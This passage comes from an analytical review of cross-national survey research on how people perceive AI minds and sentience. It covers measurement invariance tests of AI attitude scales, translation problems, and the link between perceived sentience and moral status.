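The three questions about chatbots illustrate the strongest reason for their position. When B's averages are 3.3, 2.8 and 2.8, alignment gives no difference in attitude, while an ordinary average of the three questions gives a difference of about 0.21 units. Alignment is right if the question about pleasure is badly translated. But if people in B really are more inclined to attribute pleasure to chatbots, alignment discards part of what the researchers wanted to measure. Researchers can't tell from the statistics which explanation is correct.

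Bratt tested how much the choice of method matters. Across countries, simple averages of the three questions about trust in people correlated at 0.994 or higher with scores from the alignment method. For political trust, the correlations were at least 0.983. Even answers to a single question about each kind of trust correlated at about 0.96. Comparisons over time within a country were less dependable. In Belgium, the correlation for political trust was only 0.786. The simple averages also made the results look more precise than they were.

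Such high correlations are encouraging, but simple averages and alignment can both be wrong in the same direction and still agree, as they would if self-completed questionnaires lowered all the answers about trust. The correlation across countries can also be high despite a large error for one or two of them. Where countries differ only slightly, as they may on AI sentience, even a small bias can change their order.

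A strict requirement for invariance also has drawbacks. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) describes researchers' frustration with stringent standards, and its subtitle calls invariance "rarely appropriate" for comparative research in psychology. Funder and Gardiner, whom Bratt quotes, worry that the standards will put researchers who collect data in several countries at a disadvantage to those who survey only their own campus. Much of the evidence in research on AI minds is already American, and refusing to publish imperfect comparisons would make the samples even narrower. Bratt adds that large samples make small violations easier to detect, so a strict rule could reward researchers for surveying fewer people.

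Researchers can avoid an all-or-nothing decision by reporting how much a conclusion depends on their assumption. In the example with the three chatbot questions, the difference between A and B is zero if the researchers leave out the pleasure question and about 0.21 if they count all three equally, so they should not claim that B believes more. If B's averages were instead 4.3, 3.8 and 3.8, the differences would be 1.25 and about 1.46. B would then show more belief under either assumption, unless something other than belief had raised its answers to all three questions.

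## What comparability tests of AI scales have found

Two recent studies each tested whether a short scale about AI is comparable across countries. One scale failed at the level needed to compare averages, and the other narrowly passed. Neither scale has questions about whether AI has a mind, and there is much less evidence on the comparability of scales that do.

### A four-item scale in Poland, Britain and the United States

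Talik and colleagues tested the AI Attitude Scale, which team member Simone Grassini had published in 2023. Respondents rate four statements from 1 to 10: AI will improve my life, AI will improve my work, I will use AI in the future, and AI is positive for humanity. The team compared answers from 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans.

In all three countries, the answers fitted a model with a single underlying attitude, so the scale passed at the configural level. Making the loadings equal lowered the CFI by only 0.003 but raised the RMSEA by 0.031, about twice the limit of 0.015. The fit recovered when the team let the fourth statement's loading differ between countries, so the scale reached partial metric invariance. Making the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by 0.025 and raised the RMSEA by 0.06, far beyond both limits. Talik and colleagues therefore advise against comparing average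 attitudes across the three countries.

The Polish wording may have caused the problem with the fourth statement. The Polish questionnaire says that AI technology "is positive for humanity/brings humanity benefits", giving two phrasings separated by a slash. The second is easier to accept, since a technology can bring benefits and still do more harm than good. Nobody has tested this explanation. Talik and colleagues suggest instead that people may be expressing two attitudes, because the first three statements are about the respondent's own life and the fourth is about humanity, and that people in different countries may differ in what they consider good for humanity.

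The published figures are inconclusive. Confusing statements usually correlate less with the rest of a scale, but the fourth statement's correlation with the other three was highest in Poland (0.84, compared with 0.79 in the United States and 0.73 in Britain). But the extra phrase could have raised the correlation, because "brings benefits" is closer than "is positive" to the meaning of "will improve my life".

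The fourth statement probably had little to do with the failure at the scalar level. The average answers point to the third:

| Statement | Poland | UK | US | US minus Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 | 0.45 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 | 0.55 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 | 1.31 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 0.51 |

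Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three of the statements, which a more favorable attitude could explain. But they scored 1.31 points higher on the statement about future use, which such an attitude can't easily explain. Britons' lead over Poles was also largest on that statement.

Differences in recruitment, rather than culture, could have produced this pattern. The British and American answers came from Grassini's original study, which recruited through Prolific, while a Polish survey firm questioned the Poles. The Poles were also about seven years older on average. Prolific respondents may expect to use AI more than other people who like it just as much. When Pauketat and colleagues compared two American panels in 2024, Prolific respondents were more than twice as likely as the others to have talked with a robot or AI.

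Some of the misfit may also come from how the team set up its last model. Models with equal intercepts normally let average attitudes differ between countries, so that real differences in attitude don't count against the scale. With four statements and three countries, such a model has six more degrees of freedom than the model with equal loadings. The published model has eight more (17 compared with 9), which suggests that it held average attitudes equal too. If so, the fit got worse partly because the Americans really were keener on AI. The scale might have failed anyway because of the statement about future use.

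Leaving out that statement reduces the Americans' lead over the Poles from 0.7 to 0.5 points. Britons and Poles stay within 0.1 points of each other either way. The Americans in the study were more favorable under both assumptions, but because the samples differed so much, the result may not hold for Americans and Poles in general.

### A five-item scale in 12 countries

Oksanen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, measured how confident people are that they can learn to use AI. Their 20,173 responses include those from several extra Finnish surveys. They tested the scale across countries on 13,796 people in the United States, Brazil, South Africa, Japan, Australia and seven European countries, including Germany and Finland.

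The scale narrowly passed at the scalar level, where making the intercepts equal across groups lowered the CFI by 0.009, against a limit of 0.010. It failed at the strict level, which comparisons of averages don't require. The model also fitted rather poorly before the team made anything equal. Its RMSEA of 0.109 was slightly above even the relaxed limit of 0.10 that the team had adopted for a study with so many groups.

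Oksanen and colleagues ran the same test on five samples from Finland, which gives a rough idea of how much the fit can worsen without any translation:

| Restriction added | Fall in CFI, 12 countries | Fall in CFI, five Finnish samples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Equal error variances | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Requiring equal intercepts across the Finnish surveys worsened the fit about two thirds as much as requiring them across 12 countries, even though the Finns all answered in Finnish. Some of the Finnish surveys covered only working people and others covered adults in general, so differences between samples may be enough to worsen the fit this much.

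The 12-country scale may have done better than the four-item one partly because its five statements are so alike. All begin with "I'm confident in my ability to". Four continue with "learn how to" and are about using new AI technologies if necessary, applying them in daily life, using them to solve a problem, and using them independently. The fifth is about understanding how AI works. Answers to the five statements correlated at 0.77 to 0.88.

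Statements this similar make a scale more likely to pass the test, but they also make the result less informative. The test can't detect a bias that all five share, such as a translation of "I'm confident in my ability" that is too weak.

This matters because the countries' averages were far apart. On a scale from 5 to 35, Japan averaged 19.3 and Brazil 28.7, a gap of almost two points per statement on a seven-point scale. Brazilians may really be that much more confident, or Japanese respondents may be more reluctant to praise their own abilities. Translation can't fully explain such gaps, because South Africans averaged 28.1 and Australians 21.8, and both answered in English. The Brazilian and South African samples also leaned towards educated people with good access to technology.

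Survey design probably helped too. Oksanen's team asked the same questions in every country in October and November 2024, using two panel companies, whereas Talik's team combined a new Polish survey with older data. A shared design removes some unnecessary differences between surveys, though it can't make online panels in Brazil and Germany equally representative.

The larger sample is a less likely reason, because a large sample makes small violations easier to detect, and the chi-square test did reject equal intercepts. The number of countries may have mattered more. The CFI pools the misfit from all of them, so one badly translated questionnaire affects it less among 12 countries than among three.

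The two studies also applied different tests, so the contrast between their results doesn't show that confidence in learning AI is easier to compare across countries than attitudes to AI. The degrees of freedom in Oksanen's 12-country study show that its model let average confidence differ between countries, as it should. If Oksanen's team had held the averages equal, as Talik's team seems to have done, the gap between Japan and Brazil alone would have made the fit much worse.

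### The lack of a standard scale for AI minds

Researchers need a scale of belief in AI minds before they can test whether it works across countries. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that the AIMS team looked for established questions about perceived sentience when it designed its survey and found none.

The team borrowed four questions from an older scale of anthropomorphism, but each is about a different kind of machine. They ask whether the average digital simulation has emotions, the average robot has consciousness, the average computer has a mind of its own and the average AI has intentions. Americans' average answers in 2023 ranged from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 10. If the consciousness question failed an invariance test between two countries, researchers couldn't tell whether people understood "consciousness" differently or had different robots in mind.

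Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed questionnaires that measure whether people attribute mental states to humanoid robots, screening 501 papers and including 11. Most of the questionnaires treated attributing a mind as one part of a general tendency to see things as humanlike, but Galvez and Hanono concluded that a person can have that tendency without believing that robots have minds. Researchers also disagreed about what attributing a mental state means and how many dimensions it has. Without agreement on the dimensions, they have no obvious model to test, even at the configural level.

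Scales meant to measure different beliefs can also overlap heavily. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) measured mind perception and perceived sentience separately, and the two scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 in four experiments. The team used exploratory factor analysis to see whether the questions grouped into separate factors, but this method doesn't test whether they work the same way in different countries.

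### The Awareness Attribution Scale in Italian

The Awareness Attribution Scale has 14 statements about what a being can do, such as "can have intense experiences", "can think about an idea" and "can know where it is". In *The Awareness Attribution Scale*, Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) translated the scale into Italian and gave it to 200 native speakers recruited through Prolific. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 1.16 for a rock, 2.68 for a humanoid robot, 3.77 for a dog and 4.90 for a human.

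The team started with a machine translation, which two native speakers reviewed. Back-translation revealed an ambiguity the reviewers had missed. The Italian for "can understand why it has its own identity" used *perché*, which can mean either "why" or "because", and the back-translator wrote "because". The team replaced *perché* with *per quale motivo* ("for what reason").

Sarda Gou and colleagues conclude that their results provide "evidence for measurement invariance of awareness attribution across languages and cultures", but they inferred this from similar patterns and did not fit a model to the English and Italian answers together. Answers to the Italian statements correlated well with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.89 for the robot), and the four beings ranked in the same order as in the English study.

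Neither result would reveal a biased translation. If the Italian wording had added half a point to every rating of the robot, the robot's average without that bias would have been 2.18 instead of 2.68. Alpha would be the same, because adding a constant doesn't change correlations. The order would also be the same, because the robot ranks between the rock and the dog at any average between 1.16 and 3.77.

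The robot's average is also hard to interpret as a measure of belief in machine consciousness. People in one country might agree that a robot can plan actions, and that it knows where it is because it has satellite navigation, but deny that it has intense experiences. People in another might doubt that it can plan but accept that it has intense experiences, and the two countries' averages could still match. An invariance test might detect this difference because it would affect answers to some statements more than others.

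### Tests within one country

Researchers sometimes describe a scale as invariant when they have compared only groups within one country, as with two translations of a British questionnaire about large language models. The questionnaire has five statements: I trust them, I fear them, they will benefit humankind, they will destroy humankind, and they will cause many job losses. Respondents rate these for language models in general and then for the model they use most.

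In *Developing and Validating the Arabic Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, Barajeeh, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) compared men and women among 249 Arabic speakers, about 90 percent of whom had a university degree or were studying for a postgraduate one. On the general version of the scale, requiring equal loadings for men and women lowered the CFI by 0.012, slightly more than the team's limit of 0.010. The team still counted this as a pass, partly because the chi-square test was not significant. With about 120 people in each group, however, that test could easily miss a difference.

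*Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, by AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, compared frequent and less frequent users among 576 people in China. The scales passed at all four levels. The team says its findings confirm the scales' "cross-cultural applicability", but a comparison within China can't test that. If a Chinese word for "fear" were stronger than the English one, it would affect both groups alike, and the scale would still pass.

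The English questionnaire uses "them" for language models in general and "it" for the respondent's main model. The printed Chinese translation uses *ta* ("it") for both, so its two sets of five statements are identical. Chinese respondents had to rely on the instructions above each set to know which models they were rating.

The British, Arabic and Chinese studies used the same five statements, so researchers could combine the data and directly test whether the scale is comparable across the three languages. The test would cover only trust and fear, though, and someone can fear that a machine will destroy humankind without believing that it feels anything.

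### Questions about AI sentience across countries

Searches up to early December 2026 found no cross-country invariance tests of questions about AI sentience, consciousness or mind perception. They did find tests of other attitudes to AI, tests within single countries, and cross-cultural studies that report no invariance test. A relevant test could still exist under another name or in the supplement to a study on another topic.

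Among the cross-cultural studies, the second experiment by Spatola and colleagues comes closest to a comparability test. They asked 99 South Koreans, 54 Japanese, 81 Germans and 79 Americans how far robots have intentions, thoughts and emotions, and fitted separate models for the East Asian and Western groups. They concluded that Western views of robots depend more on humanization, and East Asian views more on mentalization. This conclusion compares the strength of relationships, so it is sound only if the questions measure the same things equally well in both groups, which the researchers did not test.

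The assumption matters for Spatola and colleagues' questions about intention, which had a reliability of only 0.60 in the whole sample and which they advise interpreting with caution. If the answers were noisier in one group than in the other, intention would seem less closely related to everything else measured in that group, even if both groups thought about robots in the same way.

The five-country study of AI consciousness, *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, depends on a similar assumption. It relates consciousness to experience and agency in countries as different as India and Australia, but its abstract mentions no invariance test. Even configural invariance, which requires questions to group the same way in each country, is uncertain for such questions, since Fijians' answers about human minds formed three groups while North Americans' formed two.

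Comparability testing could start with the Awareness Attribution Scale. The English and Italian studies used the same 14 statements, the same four beings and the same procedure, so the team could fit a joint model without recruiting anyone. The robot ratings would be the most useful, because nearly everyone gave the human the highest score and the rock the lowest, so those ratings vary little. The first check would be whether the loadings and intercepts for "can have intense experiences" are the same in both languages, since that statement comes closest to describing an inner life.

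## Perceived sentience and moral status across countries

Ranking countries by how strongly their people believe AI has a mind requires equal intercepts, meaning that people with the same underlying belief give the same answers on average in every country. Nobody seems to have established this for such questions. Many psychologists hold that people in general decide whether a being matters morally by judging whether it can feel, a claim that requires less comparability between countries. If they are right, people in Lagos and Rome could disagree about whether a chatbot suffers and still agree about what would follow if it did.

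### Six countries

Earlier evidence linking perceived sentience to moral standing came mostly from Western participants. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (Jaeger and Bosten, 2026) examined the link in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. Its 1,255 participants came from Toloka, an online platform where people do small paid tasks. In every country, an entity's moral standing was most strongly related to its perceived sentience. It was less strongly related to perceived agency, defined as the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships.

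About a quarter of the world's people live in these six countries, and only Italy is Western. Luck is a poor explanation for sentience being a better predictor than agency in all six, though it could explain the result in any one country, since each had only roughly 209 participants. If the two were equally good predictors, each would have an even chance of leading in a given country, and sentience would lead in all six only once in 64 times. But a flaw in the shared questionnaire could produce the same result everywhere.

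The abstract doesn't report the languages used, the strength of the relationships or any test of invariance. Its most important omission is the list of entities that people rated. It mentions debates about abortion and eating meat, which suggests the entities were more likely to be fetuses and animals than machines. If they included no robot or AI system, the finding applies to AI only by analogy.

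AI would be a good test of whether moral concern depends on perceived sentience or agency, because animals that seem more sentient often seem cleverer too, which makes the two hard to separate. American participants in Ladak and colleagues' study rated Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, as having about as much agency as a chicken. Yet they showed less moral concern for Cicero and the other AI systems than for an ant, so agency alone brought Cicero little concern. Sentience doesn't explain everything either, since participants rated ChatGPT and a rock as equally able to feel but showed more moral concern for ChatGPT.

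Children's views of robots fit the same pattern. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared judgments about a human boy and a humanoid robot in three studies with 415 participants. Older children tended to deny that the robot had feelings and granted it less moral standing. Much else changes as children grow up, so disbelief in the robot's feelings may not be why they granted it less standing.

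### Why translation does less damage here

Suppose people in one country rate four beings from 0 to 10 on moral standing and sentience. The last two columns show the sentience ratings that two faulty translations would produce.

| | Moral standing | Sentience, sound translation | Word too weak: all ratings 1 point higher | Word means "perceiving": robot 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
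| Fish | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Tree | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Robot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Correlation with moral standing** | | **0.92** | **0.92** | **0.55** |

A translation of "sentient" that is too weak would raise the ratings of everything respondents are asked about, which would distort a ranking of countries but not the correlation between perceived sentience and moral status. A word that means "perceiving" does weaken the correlation, because it raises only the robot's rating. This second kind of error is especially likely with AI, since several translations of "sentient" also describe instruments.

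A bad translation can hide a real relationship between perceived sentience and moral status. Finding the same relationship in six countries is therefore more impressive if the translations were mediocre than if they were perfect, unless the translations themselves created it.

Translation could make survey questions about sentience and moral standing overlap in meaning. For example, a survey might measure moral standing by asking how wrong it would be to harm each being. If the Italian version used *fare del male*, which covers both harming and hurting, a participant who thinks that a robot can't be hurt would have little choice but to say that hurting it isn't wrong. The survey would then have measured sentience twice. Dreksler and colleagues avoided this problem in English by defining moral consideration without mentioning pain.

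Uneven noise could also put sentience ahead. The correlation that researchers observe depends on how reliably they measure both things:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that sentience and agency both have a true correlation of 0.6 with moral standing, whose reliability is 0.8. If people answer questions about pain consistently (0.9) and questions about social abilities less so (0.5), the observed correlations will be:

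Sentience: 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.51

Agency: 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38

"Can it feel pain?" is probably an easier question than most questions about agency, in any language. Sentience could then look like the main determinant of moral status even if agency matters equally.

The samples are also probably narrow, since Nigerians and Indians who do paid tasks online are unlikely to include many herders or subsistence farmers, who deal with animals very differently. A narrow sample usually distorts an average more than the relationship between two variables, but that relationship can also differ between groups.

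### Whether sentience is the reason

A correlation also doesn't show whether beliefs about sentience shape moral views or the reverse. A farmer who has to slaughter pigs may find it easier to believe that they feel little, in which case his moral view shapes his view of their minds. Experiments are better evidence. *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* reports three experiments, with 652 participants, in which behaviour that suggests consciousness affected moral judgments.

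Other experiments show that people's judgments of moral status depend on more than perceived sentience. *Humans First* reports six studies with 2,217 participants, most of whom gave humans priority over animals even when the researchers described the animals as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. According to *Cruel nature*, which reports four studies of attitudes to animals, an animal's harmful disposition affects its perceived moral status at least as much as its capacity to suffer does, and independently of it. If the same holds for machines, people might have little sympathy for an AI they thought both sentient and dangerous.

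In *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* (2026), Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik used direct questions, moral dilemmas and ratings of various entities to study how people relate consciousness to moral status. Consciousness was strongly associated with moral status, but participants granted moral status to some entities they considered not conscious and denied it to some they considered conscious. Participants fell into groups that made these decisions differently, and their personal backgrounds helped predict their group. According to *Minds Matter*, the project's data website, 1,143 people took part in the main survey and 350 in a follow-up. Some were paid through Prolific, and others were unpaid volunteers.

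This is compatible with Jaeger and Bosten's result, because the strongest predictor can still have many exceptions. In online samples from six varied countries, perceived sentience was the best predictor of moral standing among the capacities measured. That does not establish that people everywhere grant moral status according to perceived sentience.

### The same rule with different verdicts

Two societies could agree on how to treat beings that can feel and still treat machines very differently, because people disagree about which beings can feel. *Perceptions of Farm Animal Sentience and Suffering* (Mata, Jaeger and Domingues, 2022) found that even views about farm animals, such as cows and pigs, varied a lot between Brazil, Russia, India, China and the United States. Religion may be part of the reason. In *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism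 across five countries*, Buddhists and Hindus, who were counted as one group, were among the most likely to attribute consciousness to animals, and Muslims were the least likely. Atheists, agnostics and Christians were in between.

Religion also features in the largest comparison of moral concern for robots. Ikari, Sato and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan for *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023). Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated 13 short scenes of someone mistreating a robot, from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable. The scenes included a person leaving a robot out in the rain and a comedian jabbing one to get laughs.

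The team also looked at how these ratings related to belief in the supernatural and to two values linked with religion. The values were anthropocentrism, the view that human beings are the most important thing there is, and animism, which the team combined with the tendency to see human mental states in things. Each figure below is the change in moral care, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in the belief or value among people with similar empathy, age, education and other characteristics.

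| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the supernatural | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism and seeing human traits in things | −0.07 | 0.19 |

The main text omits the minus sign from Japan's figure for anthropocentrism, but the appendix has it. Belief in the supernatural had a small effect, but it no longer mattered once the team controlled for the two values, which seem to explain that effect.

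Ikari and colleagues did not ask whether the robots in the pictures could feel, so their results do not challenge the idea of a universal rule. A Japanese animist may object to hitting a robot because she thinks it feels the blow, while an American who puts humans first may have no objection because he thinks it feels nothing. Both would be following Jaeger and Bosten's rule, and their values would affect only whether they think the robot can feel.

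The combined animism measure includes questions about whether robots have consciousness and computers have minds. If perceived sentience leads to moral concern, people with high scores should object more to abusing robots. High scorers did object more in Japan (a simple correlation of 0.24), but they objected less in the United States (−0.25). Ikari and colleagues suggest that Americans distinguish more sharply between humans and robots, so a robot that seems close to human may put them off.

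Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 85 percent of a sample answer carefully, averaging 6 out of 7 on moral care and 2 out of 10 on animism (with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5), and that their two scores are unrelated. The other 15 percent pick a random number for each scale and give it for every item. Their averages will be near the middle of both scales, which is lower than the careful group's on moral care and higher on animism. The correlation in the whole sample would be about −0.26, although no one's view of minds had affected their view of robots.

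The American data probably contained more careless answers than the Japanese data. After the survey company removed people who failed its quality checks, the team removed another 222 Americans and 46 Japanese, for reasons such as missing answers and nonsense entries. Nobody has tested whether enough careless respondents remained to affect the results.

Japanese participants showed more moral care than Americans, by 0.54 standard deviations. A randomly chosen Japanese participant would score higher than a randomly chosen American about 65 percent of the time. Differences in wording can distort this comparison of averages much more than they can distort the relationships between measures, and the published questionnaire contains some. The person firing a pellet gun at a robot is "a schoolgirl" in English but "a person" in Japanese, and people may be more forgiving of a child. In another scene,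 the Japanese robot is bad at drawing, while the English one is "a bad drawer", which could be misread as a piece of furniture. Careless answers would also have lowered the American average.

Ikari and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their claim that anthropocentrism is the main driver of the national difference in moral care. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, and each standard deviation was associated with 0.22 less moral care. Anthropocentrism would therefore account for a difference of about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the gap.

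### What "the public" believes

Writers on AI often describe the views of "people" or "the public" based on much narrower samples. In *AI and Consciousness*, Iulia-Maria Comșa writes that the general public shows "an increasing readiness to attribute sentience to AI systems", and cites three studies.

In *Do You Mind?* (2023), Scott, Niess and colleagues showed 100 people short videos about the voice assistant Alexa, the language model GPT-3 and a robot vacuum cleaner. Many perceived some degree of consciousness in the machines. The other two studies, by Colombatto and Fleming and by the AIMS team, surveyed Americans. Comșa's abstract refers only to "the general public", but she identifies both samples as American later in the paper.

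The word "increasing" has even less support. The three studies used different questions about different machines, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. Only AIMS has repeated its question for years, and the share of Americans who think sentient AI exists has barely changed since 2021.

Colombatto and Fleming's study has circulated most widely. Most of their 300 American respondents attributed some possibility of consciousness to large language models. Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo announcement that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". This statement extends the finding from 300 Americans to the general public and treats seeing some possibility of consciousness as believing in it. If any possibility counts as belief, at least half of Dreksler's American sample would be believers too, although its median estimate was only 5 percent.

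Claims about users can omit the country where the survey was done. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* states that conversational AI systems "tend to elicit high attributions of consciousness", but the survey it cites covered only people in the United States. The paper mentions this in the next sentences but not in the general claim.

A writer can reach nearly the opposite conclusion by choosing another part of the distribution. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that about half of its respondents, from both the public and people who work on AI, strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness, but adds that belief in artificial consciousness is not entirely fringe. The statements "half the public firmly rejects AI consciousness" and "most people see some possibility of it" could both be true of the same population.

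Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* tells policymakers that they need to understand the public's perspectives. It states clearly that AIMS covers the United States, but it can still mislead readers in Brussels or New Delhi, because "the public" here means the American public. The brief also uses answers from 2023, and American support for welfare standards for sentient AI has fallen since 2021.

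### Describing, predicting and justifying

How much a narrow sample matters depends on what the survey is for. Researchers who want to describe a group's opinion need a sample of that group. Many of the claims above can be corrected by stating who was surveyed, for example by replacing "most people" with "most Americans in an online survey".

Other writers use opinion data to predict how societies will react. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* quotes Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino's warning that AI research may be leading to a future where much of the public believes AI systems are conscious. Comșa compares such beliefs to public feeling about nuclear power, which has driven policy even when it conflicted with the scientific consensus on safety.

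Predicting public reactions from a survey requires data on the people whose reactions will count. An American sample may be enough to forecast a vote in Congress, but it is little help in predicting an Indian law. Prediction also requires evidence that people act on their answers. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites a survey in which 76 percent of participants preferred self-driving cars that save the most lives, but respondents said they would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. People who favour welfare standards for sentient AI might likewise object if the standards made their chatbot slower or more expensive.

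The most ambitious use of survey data is to support a view about which beings really have moral status. Willem van der Deijl discusses sentientism, the view that dogs and children have moral status because they are sentient, and that rocks, radios and Roombas have none because they are not. Sentientism is a claim about what makes it wrong to mistreat a being, and it could be false even if everyone accepted it.

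Savulescu and colleagues give several reasons why opinion alone can't settle moral questions. Large majorities once held views about women, race and heretics that most people now consider deeply wrong. Answers to moral dilemmas can change with a person's mood or with irrelevant details of the wording. A majority can also favour itself, which is an obvious danger when only humans vote on what humans owe to other beings.

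Savulescu and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that ethicists should ignore the public. Philosophers also test their theories against intuitions, usually their own. The group argues that counting only those intuitions would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". In their view, an intuition can give some support to a moral claim, and more if people in different cultures share it, but none if it comes from prejudice or bias.

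They propose that policymakers first discard answers that depend on framing, come from people who misunderstood the question, or represent only part of the population. Policymakers would then check whether the remaining intuitions agree with serious moral theories. For example, the widespread preference for saving women over men conflicts with Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and contractualism, which asks what rules people would choose without knowing who they would be. A policy based on this preference would therefore have little justification, however many people shared it.

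This reply makes narrow samples a problem for moral argument as well as for psychology, because agreement across cultures counts as evidence only if someone has found it. Jaeger and Bosten's result is the kind of agreement that Savulescu and colleagues have in mind, but it gives sentientism only modest support. Researchers inferred the rule from participants' ratings, and the participants might not accept it if they were told it. Many people also put humans first regardless of an animal's mental capacities, and defenders of sentientism have to dismiss that intuition as a bias while relying on the one that favors their view.

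The rule people followed also differs from the one philosophers defend. The six-country study measured the perceived capacity for pleasure and pain, while van der Deijl uses "sentient" for anything with conscious experience. The ratings therefore don't show what people would think of a chatbot that had conscious experience but felt no pleasure or pain.

Shared intuitions can at most support a principle, such as that any being able to suffer deserves protection. They can't show that a particular machine is able to suffer, since most people's impressions of whether a chatbot suffers come from conversations with a system trained on human writing. If people in all six countries agreed that a chatbot suffered, the most likely explanation might be that it had given them all similar responses.
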